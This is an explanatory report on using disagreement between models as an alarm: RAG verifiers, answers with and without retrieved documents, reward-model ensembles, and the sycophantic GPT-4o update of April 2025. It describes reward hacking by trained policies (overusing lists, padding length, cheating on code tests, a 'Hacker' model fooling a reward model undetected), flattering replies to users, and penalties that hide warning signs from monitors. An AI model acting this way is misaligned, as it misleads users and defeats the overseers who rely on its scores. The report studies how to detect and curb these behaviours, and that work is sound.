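*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two checkers on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, while Jev, a model that returns only a choice and a probability, cost about 5 cents. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% and 73.3%, but Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed only 14%.

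Using both models doesn't solve the problem. They disagreed on 75 claims, of which Jev was right on 41 and GPT-6 Astra on 34, so a disagreement did little to show which model to trust. The published rates imply that Jev made 100 errors. GPT-6 Astra was right on only 34 of those claims, so both models were wrong on the other 66, and comparing their answers could not expose these errors. Some of the 66 may be faults in the labels. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an audit that found 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark.

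False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, 15,102 of the 16,371 claims are supported. GauntletScore flagged 91% of the unsupported claims but also 15% of the supported ones. Because supported claims are much more common, about two-thirds of its alarms were false. If its errors were independent, an answer with five supported claims would have a 56% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

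These alarms do harm if a system acts on them automatically. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested ways of removing or rewriting claims that a verifier had rejected. The verifier's precision was 0.401, so about 60% of what it flagged was not among the errors human annotators had marked. Repair also changed 83.5% of the answers the annotators considered clean. The repaired answers scored better on hallucination, but a system can always improve that score by deleting more of the answer.

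An entailment check also doesn't test the documents themselves. In the eleven-day failure, an answer that accurately repeated an irrelevant document would have passed. Catching the failure required checking whether the documents were relevant to the question, or using a source of information outside the documents.

### Comparing answers with and without the documents

One such source is the generator's own memory, meaning what the model learned in training and can produce without retrieved documents. The system checks against it by answering the question once without documents and once with them, then comparing the two answers. A difference means that the documents changed the answer, which may be their intended effect.

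*FIDES* (2026) uses the first half of this procedure to build test questions. Researchers first ask the model each question without any passage and drop those it gets wrong, since there would be no memory for a passage to contradict. For the remaining questions, they edit a passage to contradict the fact the model knows, for example by putting Sir Anthony Eden where the model would answer Winston Churchill.

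How often a model follows the passage depends heavily on how the passage is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, models kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in the passage. In the other, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. A third study found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that relied on its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when researchers supplied plausible text contradicting that knowledge.

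Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on 500 questions, each paired with a passage asserting a common misconception about its subject. The model answered 15% correctly. It answered 62% correctly when they used a five-step prompt: state the answer that the passage implies, state the answer from memory, compare the two, find the premise that causes any conflict, and resolve the conflict.

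In a larger test, the prompt raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% on passages that the researchers had altered to mislead, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% on the original passages. By these figures, the prompt improves overall accuracy only if more than about half of all passages are misleading, and a retriever that unreliable would not be worth running. The prompt also requires about three times as much computation.

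The comparison may be more useful as an alarm than for choosing the answer, but an alarm raised at every disagreement would go off far too often. In the larger test, the model answered 44.7% of the questions correctly without any documents and 84.9% with the original passages. The two sets of answers must therefore have differed on at least 40% of the questions, even though the passages were sound. An alarm makes more sense for facts that the model is likely to know, such as the capital of a country. The model's memory is unreliable for an airline's fare rules, which change and which it may never have seen.

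Using a model to choose which conflicts deserve attention has not helped much so far. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to score how strongly each passage contradicted the answer from memory, and used the five-step prompt only on the 30% of cases with high scores. Accuracy was 68.5%, about one point better than they would expect from choosing 30% at random.

A model's report of its memory is also weak evidence. In the five-step prompt, the model states its "memory" after seeing the passage, so the passage may influence it. Chen and colleagues also inserted a false line into the model's reasoning, saying that there was no conflict and that it would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, which suggests that the Claude models' written comparison may not have determined their answers. It is safer to ask the question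 separately, without the documents, and log the answer.

Even when a system weighs the model's prior view against the retrieved evidence, it often chooses the wrong one. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) presents a method for judging claims using both. With GPT-4o mini, the method was right 67% of the time when the evidence was correct and 55% of the time when the evidence was incorrect.

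### When memory, passage and answer all differ

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant how many days after a flight they can claim a bereavement fare. Without documents, the generator answers 90, a figure it learned in training. The retrieved passage gives a limit of 30 days. Given this passage, the generator's final answer is 60.

The entailment check compares the final answer, 60, with the passage's 30 and raises an alarm. The memory check compares 60 with the 90 from the generator's memory and raises another. Together, the alarms show that the generator neither copied the passage nor answered from memory. It may have combined the two numbers or taken 60 from somewhere else in the text. The table shows how the pattern of alarms changes with the final answer, and adds a case in which memory and passage agree.

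| Memory | Passage | Final answer | Entailment check | Memory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 60 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 90 | 30 | 90 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 90 | 30 | 30 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | No alarm | No alarm |

In the second row, the generator did not use the passage, and only the entailment check detects this. In the third row, it used the passage, so the memory check's warning is a false alarm if the passage is current, but the only sign of the error if the passage is outdated. In the last row, all three figures agree, but if the airline has since changed the limit to 14 days, they are all wrong and neither check can detect it.

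### Contradictions among the documents

The retrieved documents can also contradict each other, as when an airline publishes a new fare page and forgets to remove the old one. The generator may then follow either page and still pass an entailment check that looks for support anywhere in the retrieved text. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a two-stage detector, before writing an answer, to find contradictions between documents and between documents and the model's memory. The system resolves each contradiction according to its type and cites its sources in the answer.

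The simplest way to find such contradictions is to compare every pair of passages, which takes 45 comparisons for ten passages. If each comparison cost as much as checking a claim did for Do Rosario and Atef, the comparisons would add about 40 cents to the cost of each question with GPT-6 Astra and about a fifth of a cent with Jev.

Comparing documents in pairs misses contradictions that only appear across three or more. Suppose one page lists Vienna as a route flown by a partner airline, a second excludes partner flights from bereavement fares, and a third offers those fares on all routes to Austria. Any two of these pages are consistent, but the three cannot all be right. *MAGIC* (2025) is a benchmark designed to include such contradictions, which earlier tests rarely covered. It generates them from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, so researchers can control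 how many steps connect the conflicting statements. *MAGIC* notes that most earlier work dealt with conflicts between documents and a model's memory, and paid much less attention to conflicts among several documents.

Dates and conditions cause false alarms here, as they do with fare quotes. Two pages with different refund limits can both be correct if one applies only to tickets bought before a certain date. A checker needs each page's date and scope, which the software can easily lose when it splits pages into chunks.

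Unlike the other two checks, this one can run before a customer asks a question. An airline with 300 pages of rules could compare all 44,850 pairs for roughly $2 with Jev or $400 with GPT-6 Astra, if the pages were about as long as the documents in that test. After an edit, it would only need to compare the changed page with the other 299. Staff could then correct the pages before the retriever returned them.

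## Reward models and critics that disagree about the same behaviour

Developers can also compare components during training. When a policy is trained to earn higher scores from a reward model, its answers usually improve at first. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and it overrates some answers. Training makes those answers more common, so scores keep rising while real quality begins to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated.

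A second reward model might expose errors in the first. If the first overrates an answer because of a quirk of its own, the second will probably score it lower, and developers can measure the gap without knowing the right score. Researchers working on simulated robots used this idea before anyone applied it to chatbots.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

In reinforcement learning, a policy that favours the action its critic predicts will earn the most reward tends to favour actions the critic overrates. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. At least one estimate will be 11 three times out of four, so the higher of the two averages 10.5. Choosing the higher estimate therefore creates an upward bias of 0.5, even though the critic's errors average zero.

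The bias then spreads, because a critic learns the value of one state partly from its own estimate for the next. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that under some basic assumptions this also happens when a policy learns by small adjustments towards higher estimates. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and gives both the same target:

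y = r + γ min(Q₁, Q₂),

where r is the immediate reward, Q₁ and Q₂ are the two critics' estimates for what comes next, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the rule is a penalty on disagreement.

Suppose the second critic in the example makes errors that are independent of the first's. The policy still chooses by the first critic, but the lower of the two estimates for the chosen action now averages 9.75. That is slightly too low, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider far better than too high, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates do not spread the way overestimates do. If the two critics made identical errors, the average would still be 10.5 and the second critic would not help.

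Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that TD3's critics are not entirely independent, partly because they learn from the same stored experience. TD3 still beat the best existing methods on all seven simulated tasks tested, though it also included other changes, such as updating the policy less often.

### Halting where the models diverge

Sometimes developers have only a log of a robot's past behaviour and cannot safely let a new policy experiment. They can use the log to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and let the policy practise in that simulation. As with over-optimisation, the policy may learn to exploit situations where the model's predictions are too favourable.

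Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained four dynamics models on the same log, with different starting weights and the data in a different order. For a state s and an action a, they defined the disagreement as the largest gap between any two of the four predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖,

where f_i is the prediction of model i. They then calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of this quantity over everything in the log, and set a threshold of μ + βσ. If the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.02, for example, a β of 5 gives a threshold of 0.20. When the disagreement exceeds the threshold during a practice run, the software ends the run in a "HALT" state and assigns a large negative reward.

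This is an alarm under this report's definition. A false alarm does little harm, because ending a simulated run unnecessarily only wastes some practice. Too many false alarms are still harmful, as Kidambi and colleagues' test with a simulated one-legged hopper shows. They expressed the threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the log, and ended runs without giving the extra negative reward.

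| Threshold (multiple of the largest disagreement in the log) | Score in the learned models | Score in the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

When runs were not halted, the learned models overstated the policy's real score by 30%. With the strictest threshold, the policy could hardly practise anything and did even worse in the real task. The best threshold halted a run only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the log.

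There are two reasons for caution. Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in the real task, which developers who have only a log cannot do. Their mathematical guarantee also requires the dynamics models to be accurate wherever the software lets a run continue. The practical version checks only whether the models agree, and four models trained on the same log can agree on a wrong prediction.

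### Three rules for combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, brought these ideas to language models. They trained an ensemble of reward models and compared three ways of turning its scores into one reward. Mean optimisation takes the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, as TD3 does with its critics. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes

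mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5. Answer A is decent. Answer B gets high scores from two models and a very low one from the third. Answer C is bad, but all three models score it too high.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
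|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.5, 3.5, 0.4 | 2.80 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| C | 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.00 |

Between A and B, the mean favours B, while the other two, more cautious rules favour A. The cautious rules are right if two models overrate B, but they reject a good answer if B is excellent and the third model is mistaken. Once C is available, all three rules choose it because the models agree about it.

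The result also depends on λ. With λ at 0.1, B would beat A by 2.50 to 2.00. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

### What the first ensembles achieved

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers. Paying people to judge them all would be expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed an earlier experiment and used a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as a stand-in for human judgement. They labelled pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the labels. The members of an ensemble differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

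Coste and colleagues then optimised against the ensemble in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one. They generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, or about 75% with the flipped labels. Taking the mean score still led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped, but the other two rules did not.

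With the second method, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. To eliminate it, the researchers had to add a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's answers become less typical of the original model. A weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

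These results come from models that were small even by 2023 standards, and the design favours a positive result because the gold model defines what counts as good. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write long answers appears to have improved.

### Cheaper ensembles, and members that are too alike

Training and running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so five sets can share one frozen model. For a reward model built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they trained a number of parameters equal to only 1.25% of the model's total.

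The members of a LoRA ensemble become too similar, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the members for having different weights. With this term, the ensemble picked the answer people preferred 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the plain LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single, fully trained reward model.

They also tested whether disagreement could show that a policy had been over-optimised. In the plain ensemble, disagreement rose sharply early in training, while the answers were still good, so it did little to distinguish good answers from over-optimised ones. In the more diverse ensemble, it rose gradually during training.

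Diversity alone did not prevent over-optimisation, as the gold score still fell when Zhai and colleagues trained a policy on the diverse ensemble's average score. The gold score stopped falling when they subtracted a penalty based on the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores. Unlike the variance, the standard deviation doubles when the scores double, so the penalty stays in proportion to them. The researchers warn that the penalty can be too conservative because it also discourages good but unfamiliar answers.

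The reward models' confidence was still a poor guide to their accuracy. Zhai and colleagues grouped the test pairs by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. For the best Llama 2 ensemble, the average gap was 0.485, where 0 would mean that confidence matched accuracy in every group.

*UMM-RM* (2025) lists other designs that use fewer computing resources. One puts several scoring layers on a single shared model, and another averages the weights of several reward models into one. The averaged model may be more robust, but it gives only one score, so developers can no longer measure disagreement between the models.

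### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the most informative test of how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text). They then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. Some pairs of reward models shared their pretraining and others did not.

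Training on preferences determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so a minimum or median across several models could be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore first made the scores comparable by adding a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their ratings diverged when the researchers used them to select answers or to train a model to write answers. When picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining made different choices more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, including about answers that the others rated much lower.

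Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had been pretrained separately. When the largest reward models chose summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements revealed more reward hacking when the policy had been trained by reinforcement learning.

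They then found five reward hacks that the ensemble had failed to prevent. A chatbot trained to be helpful formatted roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries and led it to copy more from the original post. Training for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries that left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong.

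All the members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so they are real examples of answer C. Some probably began as weak patterns in the data. For instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and each reward model learned that length was good, but nothing in the data showed where the benefit ended. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for examples far from their training data. Training can push a policy into that region, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

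This helps explain why they were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues. A reward model can learn a consistent bad habit from human preferences, but not from randomly flipped labels. Language models used as judges also have this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten of them and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors.

### Grading the steps as well as the answer

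Developers can compare models that grade different things instead of training several models for the same job. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole response, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. In mathematics, developers often replace the outcome model with a program that checks the final answer against a known solution.

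A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the minimum number of weighings needed to find a counterfeit among four coins of different weights. The model began by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which reveals nothing because the sides would not balance anyway. It still gave the correct answer, two, and so earned full reward.

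Suppose a policy reasons soundly on a share α of problems and always gets those right, and reaches the right answer by luck on a share ε of the rest. Its average reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

If α is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the reward is 0.64. If training raises ε to 0.3, the reward rises to 0.72 although the reasoning is no better.

Adding the step scores to the reward, an obvious remedy, creates a new target for over-optimisation. Developers usually train the process reward model in advance, and the policy later changes and produces steps unlike any in that model's training data. Liu and colleagues also warn that using process reward models to supply the reward during training can lead to severe reward hacking.

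Ye and colleagues instead use the step scores to decide which responses to train on. Their method, PROF, generates more responses than it needs and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It keeps the right answers with the highest average step scores. From the wrong answers, it either keeps a random selection or uses the step scores to remove those that contain sound reasoning. It also balances the two groups as evenly as possible. The reward still depends only on the final answer. This weakens the incentive to inflate the step scores but does not remove it, because a response with inflated scores is more likely to be kept.

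In 2,000 samples from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, 26.28% of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning, according to Anthropic's Claude. When PROF discarded the lower-ranked half of the correct responses, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. By these figures, the flawed share fell from 26% to about 18%, and about two-thirds of the discarded responses were not flawed. That would be far too many false alarms for a system that stopped a car or blocked a customer's answer, but it is tolerable in training because the policy can always generate more responses. In the main tests, PROF improved both the final answers and the reasoning.

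A low step score and a verdict that the final answer is correct can both be right, so they don't strictly contradict each other. It is unclear how common this mismatch is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found it extremely rare on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and argued that invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer when there are so many possible answers. The two studies used different models, problems and graders, any of which could explain why their results differ.

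*PRIME* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which a response earns reward only if both its answer and its reasoning pass. This is worst-case optimisation with two yes/no scores. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, the rule raised average accuracy from 37.12% to 41.70% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.15% to 47.07% for one with 14 billion.

Developers can also filter the process reward model's own training data by discarding examples on which two labelling methods disagree. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions in two ways. In the first, Monte Carlo estimation, a model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step was accepted if any attempt reached the right answer. In the second, a language model judged each step directly. The researchers kept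 a solution only if both methods agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data.

Much of this disagreement arises because Monte Carlo estimation, like a critic, measures whether a solution can still succeed, and a capable model can recover from a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues found that a process reward model trained on the filtered data located errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, but only about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering did let them use less than half the data.

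### Looking inside the models

Some recent methods look for signs of reward hacking inside a model, partly because ensembles miss shared errors. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. The "Hacker" is a language model that earns reward for getting high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The "Auditor" is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the score, and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The researchers then use the Auditor to train an ordinary policy with the reward

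R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severe the reduction is. If the Auditor gave answer C a probability of 0.1 and γ were 1, C's reward would fall from 4 to 0.4, below that of answer A. The formula suits only positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and code gaming means passing visible tests by cheating. Adv-RM (2025) uses disagreement within an ensemble to find answers that fool a reward model, then retrains the reward model on them.

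| | Before reward training | Single reward model | Averaged ensemble | Adv-RM | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 219 | 198 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues say that Adv-RM falls short because its reward models share biases from their training data. The comparison is less informative about ensembles in general, since their ensemble used the plain average, the least cautious of the three rules. The Auditor may also miss a new kind of exploit, because it learns from the exploits that the Hacker finds and stops changing once the policy's training starts.

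In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) examine the policy instead of the reward model. For each response, they calculate how the policy's weights would have to change to make that response more likely, and compress the result into a short vector. Software sorts the vectors into two clusters, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. On logic and coding problems, the method reached an F1 of about 80%, compared with about 60% for a method that cuts the reasoning short and 40% or less for a language model that read the reasoning.

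Wang and colleagues identified hacks in the coding and mathematics tests by checking whether a model's answers disagreed when a hint changed. They hid the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, then replaced it with a wrong one. If the model was right with the first hint and wrong with the second, it had used the hint. This method resembles comparing a generator's answers with and without documents, but it only works if researchers already know where the hint is.

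### A penalty can hide the warning

Apart from MOReL's halting rule, these methods use disagreement to lower a reward or select data, and training continues without an alert. But researchers have already made the measurements an alarm would need. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance within their ensemble during PPO. When they optimised the ensemble's mean reward, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with flipped ones. Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly measured how well pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking of the policy's answers, and found that agreement fell during training. Both teams still trained for a fixed number of steps, which suited their aim of studying over-optimisation.

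A developer could instead pause training when the variance reaches, say, twice its starting level, and have people read a sample of the answers. A relative threshold makes more sense than an absolute one, because the variance started much higher when Coste and colleagues flipped some of the labels. The rule would raise false alarms whenever the policy began to write good answers of an unfamiliar kind, but a pause does little harm compared with a ruined training run.

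Disagreement between reward models would not work well as an alarm if training also penalised it. With the variance penalty and flipped labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. The rise was small partly because the policy stopped exploiting individual reward models, which is a real success. But the penalty also steers training towards answers on which the models agree, including any that they all overrate, so low variance is then weak evidence of quality.

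It would be safer to use some reward models only for monitoring. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure the results. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two models had the same pretraining, so the gap probably understated the problem.

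Even separate monitors would miss the chatbot's overuse of lists if they had also learned to favour lists. Counting the answers that contain a list would reveal it, because their share had risen to about six times its level in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues detected this with a short text-matching rule, although they had to notice the pattern first. The value of any alarm also depends on how people respond to it. OpenAI, for example, overruled a warning about its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

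## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a warning that was seen and overruled

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives a more serious example. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT responded that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

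OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The main account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while the other tests looked good. Unlike in the robotaxi crashes, the people responsible knew about the conflict beforehand, but they decided that the testers' doubts were not a good enough reason to delay the launch.

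### Several reward signals, one total

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which button a user would press. Such a model would learn from ratings of single responses instead of the usual comparisons between two responses.

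OpenAI has not published its formula for combining the signals, but a weighted sum is the simplest possibility. Suppose a user plans to spend her savings on a restaurant that serves only toast. Response A politely points out the risks, and response B calls the plan brilliant. A primary signal scores the quality of each response from 0 to 10, and a thumbs signal scores how much the user will like it. If w is the share of the weight given to the thumbs signal, then

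total = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs.

| Response | Primary | Thumbs | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (frank) | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| B (flattering) | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

When w is 0.5, A and B have similar totals even though B scores five points lower on the primary signal. When w is 0.6, training favours the flattery. The training algorithm uses only the total, so when w is 0.5, a response that scores 2 and 9 gets the same total as one that scores 5.5 on both signals.

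The example also shows how changes that are harmless alone can add up. Suppose that w starts at 0.1 and three changes to the training each raise it by a sixth. A leads by 2.6 points after the first change and by 1.1 after the second, but B leads by 0.4 after the third. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which tests many small adjustments separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model more sycophantic.

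Developers can expose the conflict by recording each signal separately. If training with w at 0.6 moves the policy from A to B, the total rises from 5.8 to 6.2 while the primary score falls from 7 to 2. An alarm on the primary score would show that training was lowering quality to raise approval, and someone could then decide whether to allow that. It would not prove that either signal was wrong, since the user may enjoy the flattery. Scoring each policy by the lower of its two signals, as the most cautious ensembles of reward models do, would keep A ahead by 5 to 2.

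OpenAI must have had the separate scores at some point to combine them. It does not mention in its account whether anyone compared them during training.

### Three good results and one doubt

OpenAI tested the finished model in four ways. Offline evaluations measured its answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mainly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Expert testers also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks".

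Only the expert testers had doubts. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The three favourable results were weak evidence on sycophancy, even though they outnumbered the one vague complaint. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. The A/B test's metrics included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A good result on that metric confirmed that the training had worked, but if users liked flattery, both the reward signal and the A/B test would favour it. The vibe checks were the only one of the four assessments that could easily have revealed the problem, and OpenAI used them to catch what automated evaluations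 and A/B tests might miss.

### How specific the warning was

By OpenAI's account, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testers were not looking for it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team thought the new version seemed off because it went too far to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

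The two accounts may be compatible if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But the decision is harder to excuse if managers had heard a specific complaint about exaggerated praise, because they would have known which behaviour to measure. A general sense that something was off would have given them nothing specific to investigate.

### Why the launch was not absurd

Even the more specific complaint was hard to weigh against the other results, because it was a qualitative impression and OpenAI had no threshold for how "off" a model could feel before a launch had to stop. The update was also supposed to change the model's personality, so some testers would probably have noticed an unfamiliar tone even if it had been an improvement. OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't calculate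 how much weight the warning deserved.

Lambert is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that new models often seem strange in ways that are hard to identify. Researchers make progress by improving measurable scores, so it feels risky to reject a model with good scores because of a hunch. The decision was also reversible. On the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI reduced the sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

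Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

The critics have the better argument, mainly because OpenAI had an option besides launching or cancelling. OpenAI describes the decision as whether to withhold the update on subjective doubts alone, but it could have delayed the launch for a few days and asked the testers for a hundred prompts that brought out the behaviour. If the new version had flattered users on, say, 40 of them and the old version on 15, the complaint would have been hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. A short delay would have done OpenAI little harm, whereas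 a bad update could reach about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. Waiting was the safer response to an unclear warning, as it was for the Cruise car in San Francisco.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI is certain that it added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from users, did not test for sycophancy, and launched the update despite knowing about the testers' doubts. It is much less certain about why the model became sycophantic.

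| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings | As a fact |
| The combined changes weakened the primary signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Each of the main changes contributed | "May have played a part" |
| ChatGPT's memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

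OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less guarded and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. But OpenAI has not published the experiment that would best settle the question, which is to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and compare the two models.

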